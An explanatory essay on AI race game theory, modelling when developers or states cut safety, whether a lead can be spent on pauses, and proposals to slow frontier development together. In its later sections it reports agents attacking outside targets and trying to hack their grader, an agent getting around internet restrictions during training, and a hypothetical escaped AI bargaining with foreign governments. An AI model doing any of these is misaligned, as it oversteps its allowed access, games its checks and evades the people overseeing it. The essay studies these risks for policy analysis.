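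Nineteen days is a long time when first place can change hands within two weeks. The order stopped Anthropic from profiting from its models by withdrawing them from sale, but it didn't give the government the ability to use them or build better ones.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a version of the proposed Manhattan Project for AI in which the United States would use emergency powers under the Defense Production Act to send chips to a guarded desert site. They note that satellites could easily spot the site and that a large fraction of the top researchers the project needed would be Chinese citizens. A rival state that had tolerated a private company might also see a government project as a weapons programme.

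Officials who believe that the first developer will gain a decisive advantage are more likely to want exceptional powers. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of RAND exercises about how the US government should respond to the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought AGI gave the first mover an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the usual government procedures that help limit any one official's power.

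### Seizure by a small group

Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI able to defeat foreign armies would also give whoever controlled it a decisive advantage over their own country. This might be a project leader, the managers of one company or part of the security services. Today, a coup requires the cooperation of thousands of soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. An AI that could do their work and obeyed every order would remove this obstacle.

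To prevent this, Katzke and Futerman want such an AI to follow moral or constitutional principles even when its operators tell it otherwise, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. Choosing those principles and checking that the AI follows them takes time and public scrutiny, and a secret race allows little of either.

A country could come first in AI while most of its citizens lost power. This is a serious problem for people who want the United States to win because it is a democracy, since winning alone wouldn't protect that democracy. Losing wouldn't necessarily be better, because a foreign winner might be just as unaccountable.

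### Whether a race would defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman combine these dangers into one argument. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, and that states know this. But if so, rivals have a strong reason to attack before the developer gains it. The AI would also probably have to improve extremely fast to outrun every rival, which leaves less time to learn how to control it, and its power would make any loss of control catastrophic.

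A developer that loses control of its AI wins nothing and might end up worse off than its rivals. Rendall and colleagues cite Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an escaped AI could send its source code and engineering instructions to weaker foreign governments, promising to help them dominate the world. Katzke and Futerman claim that loss of control is much more likely if superintelligence works as the advocates of racing say it will, but they don't estimate how likely.

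They conclude that states are in a *trust dilemma*, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. People who favour racing usually describe a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which racing is better whatever the other side does. The payoffs below, for one of two countries, show the difference. The first set is Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's illustration of the racers' view, and the second comes from Katzke and Futerman:

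| | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the chance that the other country holds back. In the trust dilemma, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent. Katzke and Futerman therefore think inspections could work without being perfect.

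The numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends on the payoff from racing alone. If that payoff were 9 instead of 2, each country would need to be more than 50 per cent sure that the other would hold back. At 10 or above, holding back would never be the better choice, however sure each country was.

The argument also assumes that states want security above all. A government that wanted to dominate others would value racing more highly. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to look different from civilian AI, which would make compliance with a treaty easier to verify. But the companies closest to automating AI research in 2026 also sell chatbots and coding tools, so inspectors might find it hard to tell the two apart.

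### A secret lead or easy alignment

A secret lead would weaken the argument, because rivals wouldn't attack a project they didn't know about. Katzke and Futerman think China would notice a superintelligence project, since it would need huge data centres, a lot of electricity and many researchers. But these signs show a project's size better than its success. Satellite images can show a data centre, but not that a model inside it has just become much better at AI research. A company might keep such an improvement secret for a few months, which could be long enough to gain a decisive advantage in an intelligence explosion.

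Secrecy would also require keeping out foreign spies, who infiltrated even the Manhattan Project. Katzke and Futerman argue that if spies can steal the research, rivals will keep pace, and if they can't, rivals may attack out of fear. Even if the secret were kept perfectly, fewer outsiders could check whether the AI was safe, and fewer people would know enough to stop its controllers from seizing power.

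If *alignment* (getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) instead proves easy, the first developer would probably keep control of its AI, which would remove one of the three dangers. But a rival country would fear an obedient superintelligence just as much, and the AI would also obey a small group planning a coup unless its makers had designed it to refuse.

If the lead were secret and alignment were easy, racing alone could be worth far more than the value of 2 that Katzke and Futerman give it, and racing might not be self-defeating. But a government could seldom count on both conditions in advance. It might not learn that its secret had leaked until an attack began, or that alignment was hard until it had lost control of its AI.

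## How the size of the prize changes the case for cutting safety

A developer that expects to keep both its lead and control of its AI must still decide how much safety to give up to arrive first. Its *safety margin* is the time, testing and restraint it devotes to reducing risk beyond what a working product needs. Cutting this margin raises both the developer's chance of winning and the chance of a catastrophe. Whether the cut is worthwhile depends on the *winner's advantage*, which is how much more first place is worth than second.

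### When a cut pays

Let s be the chance that the race ends safely, V the value a developer can expect from a safe race, and D the loss from a catastrophe. On average, the developer's prospects are worth:

sV − (1 − s)D

Suppose it skips some tests. Its chance of winning rises by q, and the chance of a safe outcome falls by d. If W is the winner's advantage, its prospects are now worth:

(s − d)(V + qW) − (1 − s + d)D

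Subtracting the first expression from the second shows that the cut pays only if:

(s − d)qW > d(V + D)

The left side is the extra chance of winning multiplied by the winner's advantage, which the developer gets only if the race still ends safely. The right side is the extra chance of a catastrophe multiplied by all the harm it would do, including the loss of the good outcome it would prevent.

As an invented example, take an even race with a 90 per cent chance of ending safely. A cut lowers that chance by 5 percentage points and raises the developer's chance of winning by 20 points. First place is worth 100:

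| Value of second place | W | V | The cut pays if D is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 290 |
| 25 | 75 | 62.5 | about 193 |
| 50 | 50 | 75 | 95 |
| 80 | 20 | 90 | never pays |

If second place is worth 80, cutting safety isn't worthwhile even when D, the harm from a catastrophe, is 0, because the developer would be risking a good result for a slightly better one. Even if second place is worth nothing, cutting safety is worthwhile only when D is less than about three times the value of first place. A government that feared the death of most of its citizens would probably set D far higher.

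The result also depends on how much speed the developer gains by cutting safety. If a 5-point cut in safety raised its chance of winning by only 5 points, the limit on D in the top row would fall from 290 to 35.

Nobody knows in advance how decisive first place will be. Suppose second place has a 20 per cent chance of being worth nothing and is otherwise worth 80. Its average value is then 64, and the cut is worth making if D is below about 40. So even a fairly small chance of a decisive advantage can justify a risk, but only if the possible catastrophe is mild.

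The rule describes one developer acting alone. If D is 200 and the winner takes everything, the developer gains 4.5 by making the cut. If its rival then makes the same cut, the race is even again but only 80 per cent likely to end safely, and each developer is 25 worse off than if neither had made the cut.

### Skill, enmity and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work on this problem cites. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level builds its AI first. A safety level of 0.8 gives the winner an 80 per cent chance of success and a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

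A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e, or *enmity*, is the winner's advantage as a share of the value of winning. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A small cut in safety, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than letting an equally careful rival win, so the gain is εse/μ. The cost is ε/n, where n is the number of teams, because the cut does harm only if the team wins. The two are equal when:

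s = μ/(en)

Suppose two teams are racing, and capability matters as much as skimping on safety in deciding who wins (μ = 1). If each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster (e = 1), each chooses a safety level of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. If each considers a rival's victory only half as bad as a disaster (e = 0.5), both choose complete safety.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the strongest team always wins, but it has to keep its safety level low enough to deter the second team from challenging it. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. The second team could win by setting its own safety just over Δ lower, for a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − e)s. It therefore has no reason to challenge if s is no higher than Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level can be at most 0.2 if the winner takes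 everything (e = 1), but it can be as high as 0.8 if e is 0.25.

In the third case, each team knows only its own capability. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | μ | e | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
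| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk, and so does a larger μ, which means that skill matters more than cutting corners. More teams usually raise the risk. Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about their own strength or their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety heavily, since it may still win if its rivals are weak too. A leader that sees a rival close behind also cuts safety to stay ahead. Teams without this information can't react to either situation.

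Armstrong and colleagues' result does not show that AI companies should hide their progress from one another. They warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs. The teams in their model also choose only once, whereas real developers can respond to their rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes nearly the opposite result from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a 2026 model in which two firms keep adjusting their speed. In that model, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a safe pace.

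### Two countries that can accelerate or hold back

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models a race in which each of two countries either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates by spending less on reducing risk. First place is worth A and second place is worth B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of winning falls to x. Both countries face an expected loss of c if either accelerates.

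Accelerating against a careful rival pays if:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

This is almost the same as the rule above. The gain in the chance of winning is 0.5 − x, the winner's advantage is A − B, and c replaces d(V + D). If x is 0.3 and A is 100, accelerating is worthwhile for any c below 20 when second place is worth nothing, but only for c below 4 when second place is worth 80.

When the condition holds, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. When it doesn't, each prefers to hold back as long as the other does, much as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. But mutual acceleration is also stable, however large c is, because one accelerating country imposes the full cost on both, so the other avoids nothing by holding back. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this could change if a second accelerating country added to the danger.

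In a repeated version of the model, the countries choose again each round until one of them develops AGI, so they also care about what ordinary AI earns them in the meantime. Suppose accelerating would bring a net gain of 10 if AGI arrived this round. If the chance of arrival is 10 per cent a round, a country has reason to stay careful as long as careful development earns at least 1.1 more per round than accelerating, perhaps because customers trust its products more. If the chance is 50 per cent, careful development has to earn at least 10 more. Restraint therefore gets harder to sustain as AGI gets closer.

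### When a moratorium is in a country's interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues ask when self-interest alone would lead two countries to pause work on superintelligence. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. In their model, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and both countries lose C if either loses control of the AI. A country that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, while a country that pauses has none.

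Racing also makes a country more likely to win, and the size of this effect depends on how uncertain the technology is (σ, or sigma). If the rival pauses, a country prefers to pause too when:

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × P − 1

Here P is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and e is the usual mathematical constant. A second formula gives the higher value of C at which a country would pause even if its rival raced. For two equally capable countries and σ at 0.1, the thresholds are:

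| Winner's advantage, W | A country pauses if its rival pauses and C is at least | A country pauses even if its rival races and C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 2.9 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 |

If the winner takes everything (W = 1), both countries race when C, the harm from losing control relative to the benefit of winning, is below 1.6. Both pause when C is above 8.9. Between those values, each pauses if it trusts the other to do so. When W is only 0.2, both pause whatever the other does once C reaches about 1. Greater uncertainty about the technology (σ) also lowers the thresholds. With σ at 0.2 and W at 1, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

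If one country is well ahead, there is also a range in which it pauses while the follower races to overtake it.

The definition of a pause is optimistic because it allows a country that pauses to win the race and guarantees that its superintelligence would then be safe. A real moratorium would stop both countries from winning while it lasted, and developers might still not know how to build a safe system when it ended.

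Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the cost of losing control as high, citing opinion polls, statements by researchers, and the safety summits and institutes of 2023 and 2024. But public concern doesn't show how officials weigh that cost against the prize, and in 2025 the White House made winning the race its main goal for AI.

### A race in which the catastrophe cancels out

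In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) reaches a much bleaker conclusion, which he first published in December 2025. He treats deploying AGI as a *real option*, an investment that a player can make now or postpone. The danger of an expensive failure is normally a reason to wait, but Tan argues that a danger both players share gives neither of them one.

Let G be the value of AGI, s the chance that it is safe, I the cost of deploying it, and b the follower's share of the prize. The two players' payoffs are:

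Leader: (1 − b)sG − (1 − s)D − I

Follower: bsG − (1 − s)D

The expected catastrophe, (1 − s)D, is the same in both lines, so it disappears when a player compares them. Leading is better than following whenever:

(1 − 2b)sG > I

As an invented example, suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that AGI is safe, deploying it costs 10, a catastrophe costs 1,000 and the follower gets nothing. Each player would rather lead than follow once AGI is worth more than about 11. But deploying AGI is better than having no AGI at all only if it is worth more than about 122. Tan calls the range between 11 and 122 the *suicide region*. If a catastrophe costs 5,000, the upper limit rises to 567 and the lower limit stays at 11. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range in which the players deploy against their own interests, without making them more eager to deploy.

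D cancels out because waiting doesn't make a player any safer. The rival deploys at once with the same chance of disaster, so d in the rule is 0. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a country that doesn't attack can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger the reason not to start one. In Tan's formula, safety rises with the time spent on research, so D would matter again if both players waited. His result therefore applies to a race in which neither player expects the other to stop.

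The same limit applies to his prediction that a "warning shot" (a serious but survivable AI disaster) wouldn't slow the race. The prize would be as large as before, but the disaster might convince each side that the other was now willing to stop.

Tan's main remedies are to make the deployer pay and to share the prize. A developer could put up a deposit that it would forfeit if it deployed AGI without a safety certificate. Tan calculates that the deposit would have to be twice one player's loss from the catastrophe to remove the suicide region completely. He admits that nobody could afford that much, but a smaller deposit would still help.

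Sharing the prize directly reduces the winner's advantage. In the example, the follower would have to receive about 48 per cent of the prize to eliminate the suicide region. A government that expected to dominate the world would have trouble convincing its rival that it would hand over almost half of the benefits after winning.

### Laboratories that choose how fast to go

Gan's model estimates how much the prize speeds up a race between companies. Three laboratories pass through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses top human experts in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its compute to use for making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the future value of all three.

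If the laboratories survive, one winner takes half of the industry's value and they share the rest equally. Arriving a month earlier raises a laboratory's odds of beating each rival by about 8 per cent. In an even race, this adds 1.7 percentage points to its chance of winning.

A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay would reduce the industry's total hazard, when all three slow down together, by at least:

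Nr + κ(N − 1)w

N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate of 0.25 per cent, κ is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and w is the share of the industry's value that goes only to the winner. With κ at 7.5 per cent a month and w at one half, the threshold is about 8.3 per cent a month. If one rule set the pace for everyone, the threshold would be r, because no laboratory could gain on another and the rule would reflect the whole industry's risk.

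Gan reports these results for different prizes:

| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's share 75% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Winner's share 50% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Winner's share 25% | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

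These figures are assumptions, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and chose κ so that the laboratories would use half their compute for research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead, a common rule lowers it to about 4 per cent. The prize then explains 44 per cent of the difference on average, compared with 65 per cent in the main case. The rest comes from each laboratory ignoring the risk it imposes on the others. The model leaves out the money companies earn from customers during takeoff, which might give them a reason to spend less on research.

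Safety work can also make a race faster, because laboratories may respond to the lower risk by speeding up. If every laboratory raised the share of its compute used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. It would fall further if the laboratories didn't speed up in response. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, requires safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. Gan therefore expects it to reduce risk without slowing the race.

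In the same model, if laboratories published every discovery immediately, they would slow to the pace set by the common rule because nobody could get ahead. Real companies publish late and keep some findings private, so they would still have a reason to race.

### How many competitors

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which reduces the chance that AGI ends in disaster. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms devote a larger share to speed, and AGI becomes more dangerous.

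In the model, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only if there are fewer than a critical number of them. Above that number, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer when the number of firms is below the critical number, because they spend enough of the extra resources on safety, but more dangerous when it is above.

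In an earlier model by one of the three economists, Polborn (2025), the danger instead arises once there are at least two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. All of them end up equally reckless even if they value the prize differently, and only the most reckless player determines which levels of danger are stable. The effect of adding competitors therefore depends on how the race is modelled. The size of the prize has a more consistent effect, since a larger advantage for the winner encourages risk in the models of Armstrong, Abraham, Roussel, Tan and Gan.

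Coming second can also have advantages. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy AI too early, but that firms may also wait to learn from a rival's experiments. If waiting were valuable enough, W would be negative and a developer would never gain by cutting safety to arrive first.

### If a rival would cause the catastrophe anyway

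In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Wioletta Dziuda explains why firms might race to build AGI they expect to be harmful. A catastrophe would hurt a firm even if it had dropped out of the race, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Developers could use the same reasoning to justify cutting safety.

The strength of the argument depends on what the rival would do. If the rival is so reckless that one more careless developer adds no danger, then d is 0 and any advantage to the winner, however small, justifies the cut. Tan assumes this, and so do Abraham and colleagues for a country whose rival has already accelerated.

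Suppose a third developer has a 40 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe later, whoever wins. This multiplies both sides of the rule by 0.6, so it doesn't change whether the developer gains by cutting safety. The developer has less to lose from its own carelessness, but also less to gain from winning, because the later catastrophe may destroy the prize.

The most realistic case is probably that the danger comes from whichever AI wins. Let p be the developer's chance of winning before the cut, and let u be the chance that the rival's AI would be safe. With first place worth A and second place worth B, the cut pays if:

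q[sA − uB + (s − u)D] > (p + q)d(A + D)

On the right, d now counts only when the developer wins, which is why its own care buys less. On the left, (s − u)D is the benefit of keeping a more dangerous rival from winning. Tan calls this the *saviour premium*. With the same numbers as before, the cut pays in these cases:

| Chance that the rival's AI is safe | Second place worth 0 | Second place worth 80 |
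|---|---|---|
| 90% | D below 414 | D below 3 |
| 80% | D below 967 | D below 113 |
| 70% | any D | any D |

When the rival's AI is less than 72.5 per cent likely to be safe, a developer benefits from the cut no matter how bad a catastrophe would be, even if first and second place are worth almost the same. A small prize therefore doesn't prevent a race between developers that distrust each other's safety work, and the developer most worried about catastrophe may be the keenest to win.

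This argument is valid if the developer is right about its rival, but it is easy to believe and hard to check. Tan notes that Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have each justified their companies' efforts partly by the danger of leaving AI to others, but at most one of them can be running the safest company. If two equally careful developers each think the other is much more dangerous, both will cut safety, which will give each more reason to distrust the other.

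### Fear of a rival's victory

The rule also assumes that second place is worth zero or more. But a government might expect a rival's victory to leave it far worse off than it is today. Second place then has a negative value, so W is larger than the value of first place. If losing is as bad as winning is good, second place is worth −100, W is 200, and the limit on D in the first example rises from 290 to 680.

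Fear of defeat can even outweigh the risk of extinction. If the government in that example considers defeat more than about 26 per cent as bad as a catastrophe, it would judge the safety cut worthwhile however bad the catastrophe is, because a worse catastrophe also makes defeat look worse. Armstrong and colleagues allow for a rival's success being as bad as a disaster, but not worse.

The forum post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* describes the opposite attitude, in which a developer thinks its values would fare better if its enemy won than if either side accidentally built a hostile AI. People who survived a rival's victory might also recover some of their freedom later, which nobody could do after extinction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that advocates of racing may overestimate what the winner would gain, and if so, they probably also overestimate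 what the loser would suffer.

According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), American laboratories and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead. But cutting safety helps against China only if it makes a Chinese victory less likely. Chinese developers have recently taken about eight or nine months to match leading American models. If that lag continued, an American company that skipped a month of testing would greatly improve its chance of beating another American company but would hardly change China's chance of winning. In the race against China, q would be close to 0, and even an enormous W would not justify the cut. Fear of China is a much better argument for haste when the Chinese developer is only a few weeks behind.

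## Whether a lead can be spent on safety

A developer that is far enough ahead could stop for a while and still finish first. Some people who worry about AI therefore favour racing now, so that a careful developer has time to spare when the technology becomes dangerous. Aschenbrenner, for example, argues in Situational Awareness that the United States and its allies should build a lead and then "cash in" parts of it, perhaps by pausing for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or by moving a large share of their compute to alignment research. He thinks a two-year lead would leave room for this, but two months would not. He considers a safety treaty with China fanciful, so he sees the lead as the main hope.

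### What it costs to get the lead

Racing to gain a lead shortens the time available for safety work before the lead can add any back. Suppose dangerous AI would arrive in 36 months if nobody hurried. One developer races, comes within reach of it after 24 months with a six-month lead, and spends the whole lead on safety, so the AI arrives after 30 months. The developer has given up 12 months of early safety work for six months of work done when the AI is within reach. Racing was therefore worthwhile only if a late month of safety work is worth more than two early ones.

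A developer may well be able to spend a lead on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei calls for slower progress now but thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023. He compares studying the models of that time to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study those dangers directly. If a careless rival would have built transformative AI in 30 months anyway, a developer loses no time by racing.

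However, racing can make rivals go faster. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the leading company has the most influence on how carefully others work, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

Aschenbrenner wants the lead to provide military superiority as well as safety, but the leader can't spend the same months on both. A country that spent all of a six-month lead on safety would reach superintelligence at the same time as its rival, in the kind of tight race he fears. It would also have to be willing to stop when it was closest to superintelligence, which is when RAND's model of repeated choices suggests that restraint is hardest.

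### How long a leader can slow down

If the follower's speed doesn't change, a leader that is L months ahead can stop for L months, or work at half speed for 2L months, before the follower catches up. Either way, the leader delays its own progress by L months.

Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, argues that the United States could stop for a month without risking its lead over China. A reader replied with a rough measure of that lead from Epoch's index, on which Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026, was six months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro.

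The follower may slow down when the leader pauses, because some of its progress comes from copying the leader. For this reason, tilmanr and Schaeffer ask how large the gap between the two countries would be if American companies slowed down. Let h be the share of its progress that the follower makes on its own. If the rest stops as soon as the leader stops, a leader that is L months ahead can pause for L/h months before the follower catches up.

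That may be too optimistic, since the follower could keep copying existing American work until it drew level, and only then have to rely on itself. Here are both cases for a six-month lead, if the leader stops completely for a year:

| Homegrown share | If copying stops at once, follower draws level after | Position after a year | If old work remains to copy, follower draws level after | Position after a year |
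|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.5 months | Follower 3.6 months ahead | 6 months | Follower 4.8 months ahead |
| 30% | 20 months | Leader 2.4 months ahead | 6 months | Follower 1.8 months ahead |

(Positions are in months of progress at the follower's old pace.)

The last two columns are probably closer to what would happen today, because American companies already sell access to models that account for most of their measured lead. A pause would give them much more time if they also blocked distillation or kept their best models in-house. Even then, competitors would still make some progress using American technology, because smuggled chips would keep working during the pause.

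mtslive's *America First* presents the most hopeful version of this idea. If Chinese progress depends heavily on American models, slowing American companies alone could slow the whole world, without a treaty. The writer admits that the evidence is thin, and wants someone to measure how much of each foreign release derives from public American models. The writer also suggests that companies could release new abilities more slowly without slowing their internal progress much. That would help to protect the lead, but it would do little for safety if the most dangerous work carried on inside the companies.

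The follower could also speed up. If it automated its own research four months into the pause and became ten times as fast, it would cover the remaining two months of progress in about six days. Theft could also shrink the lead. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the leading Chinese developer is about six months behind in mid-2026 but only two months behind after it steals an American model.

### Proposals to slow down together

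Amodei published his first essay in September 2026, after becoming convinced that AI was speeding up its own development. That July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had also alarmed him by attacking outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face, and trying to hack the program that graded their work. He feared that within six to twelve months, a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

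He doesn't want companies to stop training models. He wants them to take enough time to make each one safe, and proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so they can check whether it keeps its commitments. Banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
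3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it was starting these assessments with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. The second step is harder because some agreements to slow down might break the law, so Amodei thinks companies would need the government's support.

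In his second essay, Amodei outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a controlled pace at the frontier. He still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also wants the United States to keep its export controls while it negotiates with China.

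tilmanr and Schaeffer favour slowing down even if China refuses a deal. They call this the "Domestic-first Plan A", in which American companies agree on a pace among themselves. Abu Baker thinks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would be enough to start with. A longer slowdown would probably have to include Meta and SpaceX too, or they could use the time to catch up.

Parrack argues that the United States could slow its research without using up its lead, because its real advantage is computing power. By his estimates, a leading American laboratory could match a Chinese counterpart's research speed with less than a third of its own chips and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers. If it spent twice as much on research as its counterpart, he expects its lead would grow.

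An American laboratory could cut its research compute to the Chinese level without losing ground only if both laboratories got the same progress from the same compute. But copying and efficient engineering already offset much of the American advantage in chips, so the American laboratory would probably lose ground unless it also stopped the copying. Parrack wants companies to keep deploying AI while they slow their research, which would give followers more outputs to copy.

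### An uncertain lead and rivals at home

A leader can't safely spend a lead it can't measure. China Daily reported a gap of 3 per cent between the best American and Chinese models, and within two months 祁 reported 28 per cent, partly because the tests changed. A government relying on the first figure would have thought it had almost no lead to spend, while one relying on the second might have felt free to pause for months. If a government paused for five months because it believed it had a six-month lead, but the lead was really three months, it would end up two months behind a follower that kept its speed.

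For a company, the nearest rival is usually in the same country. The top American companies are so close together that the leader could lose first place by pausing alone for a month, even if no Chinese developer came close. If the American companies agreed to pause together, they could use the country's longer lead over China, but each would need to trust that the others weren't training in secret. Evaluators embedded in the companies could help establish that trust.

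An agreement might also favour whoever was ahead when it began. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing down. But Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, which would be surprising if they thought the plan mainly protected Anthropic.

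Smaller safety measures would use up much less of a lead. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that AI safety affects the race too little to matter, and might even help the United States. That is plausible for a few weeks of extra testing, but less so for a year-long halt while Chinese developers kept working.

### OpenAI's two pauses

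In 2026 OpenAI tested, on a small scale, what a developer loses by slowing down. On 18 August it announced that it was slowing the development and release of new models, as Dupré reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (2026). According to Axios, this included a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that the company's forthcoming Astra model might reach OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability.

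About a month later, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The company then paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet* (2026). This second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October.

The Hugging Face incident showed that isolated computing environments alone couldn't contain OpenAI's models. By 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it was training its frontier models without live internet access and could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It was also monitoring all internal uses that involved tools, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

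The pauses did OpenAI no obvious lasting harm. By 17 November, less than seven weeks after the second pause ended, its newest model was roughly level with Anthropic's best. Chinese developers seemed to be falling further behind at the time. But OpenAI says that pausing set it back competitively, and without the pauses it might have been ahead.

The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. At the recent pace of progress, losing all 25 days would have set progress back by less than one point on Epoch's index, well within the uncertainty in a single model's score. The first pause also covered only some training, and staff could presumably prepare future runs during both. The episode is some evidence that a top company can survive a pause of a few weeks, but it provides almost no evidence about a six-month pause or how Chinese developers would respond to one.

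Parrack uses the same events to argue that going more slowly might not delay a developer overall. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and he compares a steadier pace to a long-distance runner's. His argument is plausible if haste caused the failures. But if OpenAI didn't know how to contain such capable agents, a slower company might have run into the same trouble a few months later.

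### Whether a few months would be enough

Amodei thinks "even an extra year or two" of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. A six-month lead is shorter than that. If copying stopped at once, the leader could halt for a year without being overtaken only if no more than half of Chinese progress came from China's own research. For a two-year halt, the limit would be a quarter. Nobody has measured that share. If it is above these limits, a delay of a year or two would require either China's agreement or controls that slowed its own research.

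Some safety work would fit into a few months. OpenAI moved its frontier training offline within two months of the September escape. But an agent got past its restrictions only a month after OpenAI announced the first pause, so even containment took more than one attempt. Protecting model weights from a determined state would probably take longer.

The time alignment would take is even harder to estimate. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the second pause, OpenAI said companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, each document would be a *safety case*, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument of the kind used in other safety-critical industries. But OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

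AI might speed up alignment research as it has sped up other research. If it made the work ten times as fast, a six-month pause would be worth five years of work at today's pace. But researchers would then have to rely on systems they were still trying to determine whether to trust, and any part of the work that needed human judgement would go no faster.

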